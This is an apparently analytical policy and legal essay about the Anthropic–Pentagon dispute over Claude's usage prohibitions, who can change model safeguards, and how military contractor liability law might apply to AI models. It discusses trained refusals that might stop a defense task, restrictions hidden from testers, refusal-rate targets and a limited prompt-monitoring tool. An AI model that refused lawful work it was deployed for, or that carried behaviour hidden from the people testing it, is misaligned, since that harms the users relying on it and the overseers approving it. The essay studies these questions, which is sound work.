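If the managers of an AI company decide which military operations a model may support, they are making decisions about war without answering to the public. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can dismiss those managers. Trump made a cruder version of this point when he wrote that such decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Company rules also pose a practical problem, because a commander who uses products from several of the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements for classified networks could hardly keep track of a separate set of moral rules for each.

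A restriction could also interfere with an operation that has already begun. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. By his account, Anthropic was offering to relax a rule, but in an emergency the permission may come too late. For example, a swarm of drones could approach a base faster than its crew can approve each shot, and the crew would need the company's permission before letting the defences fire automatically.

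The Pentagon also points out that it asked only for lawful uses. Military operations are already subject to the Constitution, statutes and the law of war, and elected officials can tighten the law if it is too permissive. Extra company rules would override those officials' choices. But on a classified network, the Pentagon's own lawyers will often decide whether a particular use is lawful, and few outsiders will be able to check their work.

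The argument about interrupted operations depends heavily on which safeguard is involved. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot access, alter or shut down that model. If the Pentagon broke the policy during a battle, the breach would not stop Claude from working. Anthropic could complain or go to court later if it learned of the breach.

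A refusal that Anthropic has trained into Claude is different, because it could stop a task without anyone at the company intervening. Writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, Katsas said that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority considered this a risk even if Anthropic had no access to a delivered model, because the company could put the restriction into the next version.

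However, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it for operational use. Lin noted that the government's file did not explain why such tests would miss a hidden restriction. Tests could miss one in any company's model, so the fear of unexpected refusals is a better argument for thorough testing than for excluding one supplier.

Michael has sometimes described Anthropic's terms as more restrictive than they were. In a television interview on 20 November, reported in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company barred using Claude for "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". But RedState's summary of the D.C. Circuit's ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. Lin's account also suggests a narrower disagreement, because by the end Anthropic objected to only two uses. Michael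 may have been referring to earlier terms.

### Why Anthropic wouldn't drop the two prohibitions

A developer sees its model fail thousands of times during training and testing, so it may know about weaknesses that a customer has not yet encountered. Amodei appealed to this knowledge in an email to the Pentagon on 15 January. He wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. Anthropic believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be.

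On this view, the prohibition is like the weight limit on a bridge. An engineer who rates a bridge for twenty tonnes isn't taking command of the tank crews who want to cross it, but would share the blame for approving sixty tonnes because the army insisted. A developer would similarly share the blame for supplying a model for a use it believes the model can't support, even if an official has formally accepted the risk.

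This is a strong argument against using today's Claude in autonomous weapons, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban. Amodei himself referred to what "today's technology" can do safely. If the Pentagon tested a later version in a particular air-defence system and found that it made fewer mistakes than the existing software, the developer's objection would be much weaker. Agreeing on such a test, including the pass mark and who would run it, could have given both sides a way to settle the dispute.

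Anthropic's argument about surveillance is partly technical too. The company warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which a test could confirm or refute. Anthropic also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". This may well be true, but it is a judgement about politics and law. The Pentagon's appeal to elected government is most convincing here, because knowing how Claude behaves doesn't give Anthropic any special authority to make that judgement.

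Anthropic doesn't need special authority to decline a sale, though. Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted, and a supplier can object to something on moral grounds without being an expert in it. Refusing to sell leaves the government free to buy elsewhere or build its own model. It gives the supplier control over the military only if no adequate substitute exists, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

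### Who can change a safeguard, and who hears about it

OpenAI and Google stayed on good terms with the Pentagon, and their arrangements are harder to examine than Anthropic's because no court has set out the facts. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards, provides its models only through the cloud, and involves staff with security clearances. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to press reports, but this is unconfirmed because its terms for classified networks are not public.

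| Arrangement | Who can change a safeguard | Who must hear about a change | What the developer sees after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original terms | Anthropic can change Claude's training, but only by supplying a new model; both sides must agree to change the usage policy | The Pentagon tests and approves each new model before operational use | No prompts and no risk scores |
| OpenAI's terms, as OpenAI describes them | OpenAI | Unknown; the government redacted the contract's "System Oversight" section | Possibly more, through cloud services and cleared staff |
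| Google's terms, as reported | Google, when the government asks | Google would at least receive the request; other duties are unknown | Unknown |

Under Anthropic's terms, neither side could change a trained refusal on a military network by itself. Anthropic could train a new model but needed the Pentagon's approval to install it. The Pentagon could reject the new model and keep the old one, but could not retrain it. This arrangement's weakness is that it is slow. When a refusal gets in the way of urgent work, the military has to wait for Anthropic to retrain the model, if Anthropic is willing to do so.

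Lin's findings also correct the blogger thezvi's account of Claude Gov, in which Anthropic's staff could monitor queries and separate filters could block them. According to Lin, Claude Gov has a limited monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score. The tool cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Her account is better supported because it draws on court filings that the government did not dispute.

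If OpenAI's description of its terms is accurate, the company has more control over safeguards than Anthropic had. It could tighten a filter without asking the Pentagon and refuse a request to loosen one. Keeping models in the cloud also makes it harder to build them into a drone that must work offline, although it wouldn't prevent an officer from using a cloud model to choose targets. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". He was writing about a rival, hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with his own company.

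OpenAI's discretion is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's position. Under the January policy, its contract should contain the "any lawful use" term, yet OpenAI claims the power to make its models refuse lawful requests. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would seem to apply to that power as much as to Claude's training. National Law Review warns that the ruling could let the government use the 2018 law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants. OpenAI may therefore have full discretion only until the Pentagon objects to how it is used.

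The arrangement reported for Google would come closest to what the Pentagon wants, because the government would decide on changes and the company would make them. It could make responsibility fairly clear if officials had to put each request in writing. But Google would still need to warn them about side effects, such as the loss of other skills that EdgeRunner measured, because an official who asks for a lower refusal rate may not know about them.

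Less is known about the other companies in the May agreements. The January policy suggests that their contracts should also permit any lawful use. Without published terms, the public can't tell whether any of these companies may refuse to change a safeguard, or whether they would learn that someone had changed it.

### What the developer cannot see

Asked about the strike on the Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude. Lin's findings make his answer believable, since Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors and cannot see what anyone then asks it. His answer does not show whether the military used Claude in that strike.

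This is a serious problem for Anthropic's original terms, because a company that cannot see how a customer uses its model cannot tell whether the customer is respecting a prohibition. Enforcing Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare therefore depended on the Pentagon's honesty or on a leak. The lack of visibility also weakens the argument that the developer knows best where the model is unreliable. Anthropic knows how Claude fails in its own tests, but it may never hear how Claude fails in a military headquarters. The company told the court that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, it had received only positive feedback from its government customers. Claude may have performed very well, but users on classified networks may also have had little reason, or no permission, to report its mistakes.

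OpenAI's cleared staff might do better, since an engineer placed at a headquarters can see the model in use. But a clearance doesn't entitle the engineer to tell uncleared colleagues about a failure, and those colleagues may include the people who train the next model. After a strike like the one in Iran, an OpenAI employee could know what happened while the chief executive does not. Google, if the reports are right, might have to change a setting knowing only the purpose stated in the request.

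The Pentagon could reduce the problem without giving up any authority over operations by agreeing to tell a few people with security clearances at the developer about serious failures, including what the model had been asked to do. The developer would then know what to fix and when to warn other users. This would address much of the concern about reliability, but it would not satisfy a company that wants to enforce a prohibition.

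At present a developer may have good reason not to ask how the military uses its model. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael listed Anthropic's questioning of an operation among the things that made the company a greater risk. Other developers that want to keep their contracts may decide it is safer not to know, and the officials running an operation would then lose a warning they might have wanted.

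### Michael's remark about safeguarding models

In June 2026, three months after he wrote that memo, Michael said that AI companies must safeguard their models. The remark is consistent with his earlier position if he meant protection against theft, tampering or misuse by outsiders. In the memo he had described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". In May he had called Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software, "a separate national security moment", and an official worried about hackers getting hold of such a model would want its developer to guard it.

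The remark is much harder to reconcile with Michael's position if safeguarding includes limits on what the military may do. He celebrated the D.C. Circuit's ruling by writing that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command". In November he said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because of its terms of service. Together, these statements suggest he thinks companies have a duty to protect their models from everyone except the Pentagon.

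That policy is coherent but may be hard for developers to carry out. A model trained not to help criminals break into computers may also refuse to help a military cyber unit, as models refused student defenders in the Scale Labs study. The developer could make a separate military version that refuses fewer requests, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but would then have to trust the Pentagon to keep that version away from everyone else.

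## A helicopter escape hatch and the legal test for government-approved designs

The courts in Anthropic's case considered how far the Pentagon may punish a company for refusing to change a safeguard. A company that agrees to a change instead risks a lawsuit from people the system later injures. In many such suits, US courts apply the government contractor defense, which took its present form in a case about a helicopter.

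On 27 April 1983, a Marine Corps CH-53D helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that had built the helicopter. He argued that the copilot's escape hatch was useless under water because it opened outwards against the water pressure, and that other equipment obstructed the handle. He also blamed the crash itself on Sikorsky's repair of part of the automatic flight controls. A jury awarded him $725,000 without stating which of the two claims it had accepted.

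An appeals court overturned the award. It held that Boyle's father had not shown that Sikorsky's repair work, rather than the Navy's, caused the malfunction, and that federal law shielded Sikorsky from the claim about the hatch. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that such a shield exists. It did not decide whether Sikorsky qualified. Because that is normally a jury question, the Court sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify whether any reasonable jury could have found against Sikorsky.

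### Why the family sued the builder

For much of US history, nobody could sue the federal government for negligence. ROA (2026), an organisation for military reservists, gives the example of parents whose child was killed by a careless Post Office driver. They could get compensation only by persuading a member of Congress to push through a private relief bill. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 largely ended this by letting people sue the United States for harm that its employees negligently cause, much as they could sue a private person.

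The Supreme Court limited the Act in Feres v. United States (1950), holding that it does not cover injuries that members of the armed forces suffer in the course of their service. The Court has justified this rule, known as the Feres doctrine, by pointing to the separate system of military benefits and to the damage to discipline if soldiers could challenge their superiors' decisions in court. The doctrine applies only to injuries connected with military service, so a soldier hit by an army truck while on leave can still sue.

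Boyle died on a training flight, so his family could not recover damages from the Navy and could only sue the helicopter's builder. If the builder also has a complete defence, a family in this position receives military benefits but no damages.

Several lower courts had based the contractor defense on Feres. They reasoned that contractors would raise their prices to cover damages, so the government would end up paying for injuries the law had shielded it from. The Supreme Court rejected this basis because it would protect companies both too much and too little. It would protect a company that sold the military an ordinary helicopter from stock. But because Feres applies only to service members, it would not protect a fighter jet's maker from a civilian's claim over engine noise, even if the government had chosen the engines.

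### The three conditions

The majority relied instead on the Act's exception for "discretionary functions", which keeps the government immune when its officials make policy judgements. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that choosing a design for military equipment often requires such judgements, "including specifically the trade-off between greater safety and greater combat effectiveness". A jury that made the builder pay damages for the design would be second-guessing the officials who made that trade-off, and the builder would pass most of the cost on to the government.

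Under the test that the Court adopted, state law cannot make a company liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved specifications that were reasonably precise;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier told the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions are meant to ensure that a government officer, and not merely the company, considered the disputed feature. The third removes a reason to keep quiet about dangers, since a company might otherwise lose the contract by reporting one and risk nothing by concealing it.

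Scalia gave two examples of when the defense would not apply. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outwards, the government has no real interest in that feature. If the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but leaves the construction to the manufacturer, state law can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can provide both the feature and the cooling capacity.

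The Court also considered a stricter rule used by the Eleventh Circuit (the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama). That rule protected only companies that had either played little or no part in the design, or had warned the government of the risks, told it about alternatives and received clear permission to go ahead. Scalia wrote that this might be "a perfectly reasonable tort rule" but that it would discourage companies from helping with design. A company therefore doesn't lose the defense by designing a system jointly with the government, even if it wrote the specifications itself.

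The majority's opinion doesn't describe any trade-off behind Sikorsky's hatch, and the test doesn't require one. Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that the approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. However obvious the defect was, the company would still be protected if it had missed it too. Brennan also pointed out that Congress had resisted contractors' long campaign for legal protection. According to Clark's *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (Notre Dame Law Review, 2017), many critics have found the ruling hard to reconcile with Scalia's usual dislike of judge-made law.

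### When a signature counts as approval

Lower courts soon had to decide how closely an official must look at a design before a signature counts as approval. In the Fifth Circuit's *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp* (1989), the families of five Navy divers sued the company that designed a diving chamber on the submarine USS Grayback. The divers died in January 1982 while draining the flooded chamber. A ventilation valve was not fully open, so a vacuum formed as the water left. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp* (1986), the trial court, the Eastern District of Texas, found that the cause of death was "vacuum induced bends".

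The Navy had set out its requirements for converting the submarine in a 339-page document, which included two pages on the chamber and a one-page diagram of the system for flooding and draining it. General Dynamics sent 37 employees to the shipyard, where they turned these requirements into 71 pages of detailed drawings. A government employee signed every drawing in a box marked "approved", but the Navy never did a formal design or safety review. Under the design in the drawings, the diver who drained the chamber could not tell whether the valve was fully open. The Navy's concept had called for an air-filled "control bubble" where a diver could operate all the necessary controls, but General Dynamics put the valve's hand wheel next to the bubble, where a diver inside could not reach it.

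The Fifth Circuit upheld the judgment for the families. Later courts cite its opinion for the rule that approval must be more than a rubber stamp, and that the government does not exercise discretion by "merely accepting" a contractor's work. The 71 signatures showed that somebody had received the drawings, but without a design review, there was little evidence that anyone had considered the missing indicator. The trial judge assigned 20 percent of the fault to the Navy and 80 percent to the company.

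General Dynamics fared better in *Harduvel v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1989). Captain Theodore Harduvel died when his F-16 fighter hit a mountain ridge in South Korea in November 1982. His widow argued that chafing, in which wires rub against one another or the airframe, had caused an electrical failure that knocked out his instruments. The company blamed a reaction to medication and his decision to fly into cloud. A jury awarded $3.1 million, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed the verdict.

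The court did not need to decide why the aircraft crashed. Even on the widow's account, wire chafing was a risk of the whole F-16 design, which had more than eleven miles of wire in a small airframe, and the evidence showed that the Air Force knew about it. The Air Force had compiled field reports of chafing, had a specification against it for all aircraft, and had commissioned a training film about it from General Dynamics for its maintenance crews. It had kept buying F-16s since 1979 "with full knowledge of the chafing problem".

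The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, also ruled for the manufacturer in Kleemann v. McDonnell Douglas (1989), a suit over the landing gear of a Navy F/A-18 fighter. Courts have since cited Harduvel and Kleemann for the principle that sustained back-and-forth between a company and an armed service can count as government approval of the resulting design. Trevino is compatible with this principle. In a later case that cites Trevino, the Fifth Circuit confirmed that the government can approve specifications it did not prepare.

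A long working relationship is not enough, though. The Navy operated the Grayback's chamber for 13 years before the accident, and its personnel noted at least four times that the valve control was hard to turn. The Air Force's film and reports, by contrast, concerned the same hazard that Harduvel's widow blamed for the crash. Similarly, a trial court quoted by the law firm Goldberg Segalla said the defense does not apply if the government approved only "imprecise or general guidelines" and the contractor kept its discretion over the feature. How informal an approval may be was at issue again in the Combat Arms earplug litigation.

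### Limits from 2026

*Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided by six votes to three on 22 April 2026, concerned a contractor that had allegedly disobeyed the military. Fluor provided logistics at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, under a policy that required contractors to hire Afghans. One of the Afghans hired, Ahmad Nayeb, was a Taliban operative. In 2016 he built a bomb inside the base, partly with tools he did not need for his job, and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to stop him and was left permanently disabled. The Army had approved Nayeb for employment although it knew of his past involvement with the Taliban. But its investigation mainly blamed Fluor, whose staff had failed to escort and supervise him as the company's contract and the base's rules required.

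Lower courts had dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court reinstated it. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Boyle protects a contractor only where the government directed it to do the very thing in dispute, and that the government had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's alleged negligence. He compared Fluor's contract to the one for the air conditioner. He also restated the limits of Boyle more firmly, writing that there would "generally be no preemption" for stock equipment or where the specifications say nothing about the defect. (Preemption here means that federal law displaces the state law under which the victim is suing.)

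A lower court must still hear the claims against Fluor, so the ruling does not make the company liable. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* suggests that Fluor try to show that the government "either expressly or tacitly approved" its performance. Justice Samuel Alito expected such an argument and thought it a reason to bar the suit, warning in his dissent that courts would end up judging how the military had weighed the risk of employing Nayeb. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that the decision overrides similar tests in other appeals courts, and that Congress could restore broader protection by statute.

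Contractors may also find it harder to end such cases early. Another Supreme Court ruling, GEO Group, stops a contractor from appealing at once when a trial judge rejects its claim to share the government's immunity. The law-firm newsletter *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 1* predicts that more cases will reach the stage where the parties must hand over documents. A company that has worked closely with the military would then need records of what officials actually decided.

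The other important case of 2026 at first seemed to expand contractors' liability, but then collapsed for an unrelated reason. In 2024 a jury found the contractor CACI liable for conspiracy to torture and mistreat detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and awarded three men $42 million in total. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, that decision required a contractor claiming the government's immunity to prove that the government had specifically authorised its conduct.

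On 28 August, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), the Fourth Circuit withdrew that decision and ordered the case dismissed. The men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in US courts for breaches of international law. In June the Supreme Court had held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under that statute for modern human rights abuses. CACI therefore won without showing that the government had authorised anything, and the March ruling on immunity no longer binds lower courts.

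Foreign civilians injured by a military AI system now have one fewer way to sue. They could try a claim under state law, as the plaintiffs in Cisco are now doing, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). The company could then argue that the military chose the feature that caused the harm.

### Is a refusal rate a specification?

These cases all concern equipment or services, not machine-learning models. Applying the three conditions to a language model is therefore an argument by analogy, and a court might not accept it.

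A court might first ask whether Boyle applies. In Hencely, the Supreme Court distinguished Boyle's contract to supply equipment from Fluor's contract to perform services. It also noted that the Pentagon had warned contractors in 2008 that Boyle covers only procurement. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and posts engineers to a military headquarters is arguably selling a service. Prototype agreements fall outside the usual procurement rules, so lawyers could also dispute whether Boyle covers them. If Boyle does apply, the outcome depends largely on what the government approved.

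| What the government approved | Closest comparison in the cases | Would it count as a reasonably precise specification? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's public model, unchanged | Helicopters that an officer orders by model number | Probably not |
| A contract term requiring "minimal refusal rates" | General guidelines that leave the details to the contractor | Probably not, since it gives no number and names no requests |
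| A refusal rate of at most 5 percent on 500 listed requests | An air conditioner with a stated cooling capacity | Yes for refusals of those requests, but not for the model's other behaviour |
| A named version, after officials have compared its refusals and its errors with those of other versions | The F-16's wiring | Probably, for the errors that officials knew about |

A precise number can still leave out what matters in a particular accident. In the motor-pool example, a soldier is injured because an edited model gave a mechanic wrong advice about brakes. The soldier would be suing over the bad advice, which a target for refusals doesn't cover. The defense would probably fail if the developer could have met the target while keeping the model's knowledge of maintenance, because it could then have satisfied both the contract and an ordinary duty of care, like the maker of the air conditioner.

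The developer's legal position is stronger if it could meet the target only by weakening the model's other skills and an official understood this. The official would need to see results like those from EdgeRunner's tests of its own military model, in which stronger editing cut refusals further but did more damage to other skills. An official who chose strong editing after seeing such results would have made the kind of trade-off that Scalia wanted to protect. If the official had seen only the refusal rates, the case would look more like Trevino.

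The answer could also be different if the accident resulted from an answer the model should have refused to give. If the 500 requests included some for explosive recipes and the contract required the model to answer them, a state-law duty to refuse would directly contradict the contract, just as a duty to fit an inward-opening hatch would have contradicted Sikorsky's specifications. If the list contained only harmless requests, the government would not have approved anything about dangerous ones.

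Frequent updates make rubber-stamp approval more likely. An official who must release a new version every month may approve each one as routinely as someone at the shipyard signed the Grayback drawings. But a long exchange of messages about one filter, in which officers explain why it obstructs their work and engineers explain what it prevents, could be better evidence of approval than a formal specification. A single request would be weaker evidence. In Griffin v. JTSI (2008), a federal court in Hawaii applied the rubber-stamp test and decided that a request from one individual was not a specification. An officer's spoken request to an engineer at a headquarters might fail in the same way.

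### Conformity when behaviour is statistical

An inspector can check which way a hatch opens, but a model may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. A specification for a model's behaviour therefore usually has to be written as a rate, which tests can only estimate.

Suppose a contract allows at most 1 percent of answers about vehicle maintenance to be wrong, and a test of 500 questions finds five wrong answers. The measured rate is exactly 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval), so both sides could claim that the test supports them. To show with similar confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent, the developer would need about 300 randomly chosen questions with no errors.

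The contract could avoid this argument by defining conformity as passing a named test. The developer would then conform whenever the model passed, even if mechanics asked questions quite unlike those in the test. A limit on errors in actual use would protect the mechanics better but might be impossible to check. Anthropic, for example, cannot see what military users ask Claude.

One disastrous answer also would not prove that the model failed to conform, since a limit of 1 percent allows some wrong answers. Harduvel helps the developer here because the Eleventh Circuit distinguished shoddy workmanship, which the defense does not cover, from "an intended configuration that may produce unintended and unwanted results". A badly fitted wire in one aircraft would be shoddy workmanship, whereas chafing throughout the fleet was a result of the design. Every copy of a model has the same weights,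 so a mistake that the model learned in training resembles the fleet-wide problem. The comparison holds even though nobody chose the individual weights, since nobody at General Dynamics chose where each wire would rub.

For a model, shoddy workmanship might mean installing the wrong file, leaving out a filter that the contract required, or changing the system instructions without permission. A developer that did any of these would have departed from the approved design, and after Hencely it could hardly claim that the government had directed the change. The same problem arises if an official approved version 3 but the mechanic was using version 4. With updates every few weeks, a developer could easily lose the defense because its paperwork describes an earlier model.

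### What the developer knew

The third condition covers only dangers that the supplier actually knew of. In *Perez v. Lockheed Corp* (1996), a case about aircraft wiring, the Fifth Circuit required the plaintiffs to offer evidence that the manufacturers knew of a danger created by the design and that their failure to warn of it caused the accident. Showing that a careful company would have found the danger would not be enough. The Supreme Court had rejected the Eleventh Circuit's stricter rule partly because it would have put a company at risk "unless it identifies all design defects".

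Evaluations make it harder to say what a company knew. Suppose a developer edits a model to reduce refusals, runs automated tests on forty subjects, and the score for ground maintenance drops by a fifth. If an engineer reports the drop to a manager as a safety problem, the company plainly knows of a danger. If the engineer notices the drop but attributes it to chance, a jury would have to decide whether a hint amounts to knowledge. If nobody opens the results file, the company would have the data, but no employee would know about the drop.

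Even an engineer who took the lower score seriously might not think of a mechanic repairing brakes. An officer who knew how the motor pool used the model could make that connection at once, but only if the developer shared the score. Sharing it would also help the developer in court, because a supplier does not have to warn the government about something the government already knows. General Dynamics benefited from this rule in Harduvel because Air Force reports showed that the service knew about chafing.

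A general disclaimer would probably help a developer much less. Almost every developer tells users that its model can make mistakes, but this doesn't tell an official about any particular fault. The Air Force knew about a specific brake fault in a specific aircraft. A comparable warning would name the version of the model, the task and the measured loss of accuracy. The risk forecasts that the four AI companies must give the Pentagon could serve as such warnings if they included this detail.

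The condition also discourages a company from hiding what it has found but gives it little reason to look, a weakness that matters more for models than for helicopters. A developer that never tests maintenance questions after an edit has no bad result to disclose. It might still lose the defense under the first condition, since it would struggle to show that an official had considered a loss of skill that nobody had measured. But if the official had approved the edited version in detail and neither side had thought to test its maintenance advice, the developer could argue that it met all three conditions, and the injured soldier might recover nothing from the developer or the government.

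## The Combat Arms earplug: a design changed at the military's suggestion

The Combat Arms earplug contained no AI, but it was developed in much the same way as a jointly developed model. The company made a prototype, an Army official explained what was wrong with it, and the company changed it. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly current or former service members, later sued because they believed the earplug had failed to protect their hearing. The company replied that it had built what the Army asked for. In July 2020, Judge M. Casey Rodgers rejected that defence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida. Her ruling, *In re: 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation*, reconstructs the design from emails, drawings and meeting notes.

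### Two earplugs on one stem

An ordinary earplug protects a soldier from gunfire but also muffles orders and approaching vehicles, so many soldiers didn't wear one. The Combat Arms earplug let soldiers choose between two ends. The olive end was an ordinary plug for steady noise, such as engines. The yellow end held a small filter with a 0.3-millimetre hole at each end, which let quiet sounds through and blocked louder sounds more. According to the Army's fact sheet, *The Combat Arms Earplug*, the filter reduced a 110-decibel bang by 8 decibels and a 190-decibel one by 25.

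Both ends came from the UltraFit, an earplug with three soft rings, called flanges, that seal the ear canal. Aearo Technologies had patented the UltraFit in 1989. The filter came from ISL, a French-German military research institute. A short stem joined the two ends, so when a soldier inserted one end, the other stuck out of the ear. Aearo began selling the Combat Arms plug in 1999. 3M bought Aearo in 2007 and withdrew the plug in 2015.

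### How the plug became shorter

Aearo and the US Army first discussed the idea in December 1997, at a meeting with ISL in Maryland. ISL offered three options: two separate plugs, one plug with a hole that the user could close, or a two-ended plug. Doug Ohlin, who ran the Army's hearing conservation programme, said that the Army would want only the two-ended plug because it was easier to hand out and use. Aearo scientist Elliott Berger recorded this in his notes. The two-ended idea already existed when Ohlin chose it, and ISL filed for a patent on it two days later.

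Aearo then designed its version alone. In March 1998 it sent Ohlin 25 samples. There is no evidence that he had asked for them, or that the two sides were in contact over the next year.

The important exchange began on 6 April 1999, when Ohlin asked an Army board for a larger earplug case because the samples didn't fit the standard one. On 8 April, Brian Myers, a marketing director at Aearo, emailed Ohlin that the company could "probably shorten the plug" by the necessary quarter of an inch. Ohlin replied the next day that the plug also picked up wind noise and stuck out too far for the Kevlar helmet, which he called "a show stopper". At a design meeting that day, Aearo's staff noted that the military had requested a plug that fitted its case. On 12 April, Ohlin told a colleague, in an email copied to Myers, that Aearo would have to shorten the samples for the same three reasons.

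Ohlin also cut down some samples himself and sent them to four other officials without explaining how he had done it. He did not tell Aearo about it.

Aearo's new drawing, dated 27 April, reduced the length from 1.588 to 1.404 inches, a somewhat smaller cut than the quarter-inch under discussion. The company made new samples, and by 12 May Ohlin had found them acceptable. He had never seen a drawing of either version. The Army placed its first order in July.

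It is still unclear who first suggested shortening the plug. Myers made the first written offer to shorten it, but he was responding to an earlier complaint, made in a conversation that nobody wrote down. Rodgers inferred that Ohlin had raised the problem, but she would not guess what he said. He may have said only that the plug didn't fit the case, or he may have asked Aearo to shorten the plug by a quarter of an inch. The first seems more likely, because Ohlin was still trying to get a bigger case two days before Myers's email.

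The change may have looked harmless to both of them. In 1997, ISL had tested single-ended prototypes from Aearo and found that a stem that was too long reduced protection.

### The test report of July 2000

In November 1999, after four months of sales, Aearo realised it had never measured how much noise the finished plug blocked. Berger and a colleague, Ronald Kieper, began testing it on people. In May 2000, Berger told Myers that the plug would continue to have problems unless the company revised the instructions.

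On 10 July the two researchers wrote an internal report, later called the Flange Report. They found that the olive end was too short to insert properly, especially for people with medium or large ear canals. The flanges left outside the ear also tended to spring back into shape, which sometimes loosened the plug without the wearer noticing. Folding those flanges back before inserting the plug solved the problem in their tests, but Aearo had not designed the plug to be worn that way.

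According to Rodgers, Aearo never shared the report with the Army. Nobody outside the company saw it until a lawsuit with a competitor, Moldex-Metric, in 2014.

The company thinks people have read far too much into this report. Aearo Technologies (2022) said in a brief for its bankruptcy case that Kieper had stopped the first test after eight people because the results varied unexpectedly. Two of the eight each had one unusually poor result in three attempts, and a third person had one unusually good result. A full test on ten people a few weeks later gave the plug a noise reduction rating of 22 decibels. The plaintiffs called that rating a cheat because it depended on folding the flanges. Aearo replied that only one of the ten people had folded them, and that a laboratory hired by Moldex in 2012 had measured a rating of 23 decibels. Army and Air Force laboratories also tested the plug and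 found that it worked as intended.

Aearo Technologies also argued that the Army knew about folding. An Army audiologist testified that Ohlin had explained it to a group of colleagues in 2001, and the Army's own fact sheet advised folding for "exceptionally large ear canals". The fact sheet is the company's best evidence, because the Army wrote it. But its advice covered only those unusual ears, and Aearo's researchers had also seen the problem in medium ones. A soldier with medium ear canals would have had no reason to fold anything, and might not have noticed the plug working loose.

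### Why the defence failed

The two sides agreed on most of these events but interpreted them differently. The company said the Army asked for a two-ended plug, reviewed the samples, requested changes and approved the result. The plaintiffs argued that Aearo designed the plug itself, discovered that it could fail and kept selling it without properly telling the Army. 3M and Aearo claimed the government contractor defense, whose three conditions the Supreme Court set out in the helicopter case. Rodgers rejected the defense without leaving the question to a jury.

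One reason was that Aearo had no contract with the Army when it designed or shortened the plug. Orders from July 1999 onwards were for a finished product, and the first formal supply contract came in 2006. Rodgers concluded, after what she described as considerable deliberation, that the defense protects companies doing design work the government has contracted for, not companies that develop a product in the hope of selling it.

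Rodgers then found that the company would have lost even with a contract, because the Army had not approved reasonably precise specifications. Sometimes a contract or an official manual sets out the design in detail, but Ohlin himself had written in 2006 that the Pentagon had no specification for this plug. In other cases, such as the F-16 wiring case, officials and engineers work out a design together over a long period. Here Rodgers found only two short emails. Aearo had nearly thirty pages of drawings and descriptions but sent the Army none of them.

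The fact that the company had designed the plug did not by itself rule out the defense. In Brinson v. Raytheon, a case Rodgers discussed, the manufacturer had designed and patented a rudder device for a training aircraft without any government input, and the defense still succeeded. Air Force engineers had the drawings, checked the assembled aircraft against them and held many meetings about the device. When some of its rods bent, the Air Force ordered replacements of the same design. The earplug's simplicity did not matter either. In another case, even the contract for a linemen's leather belt contained more than 11 pages of specifications.

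The company argued that the samples it gave Ohlin were "far better" than drawings. This is partly right, since anyone can measure an earplug with a ruler, and no drawing would have shown that the plug could work loose. Only tests in people's ears could reveal that, and Aearo hadn't yet done any, so Ohlin could not have weighed the risk when he accepted the samples. Rodgers found no evidence that Ohlin had meaningfully evaluated them.

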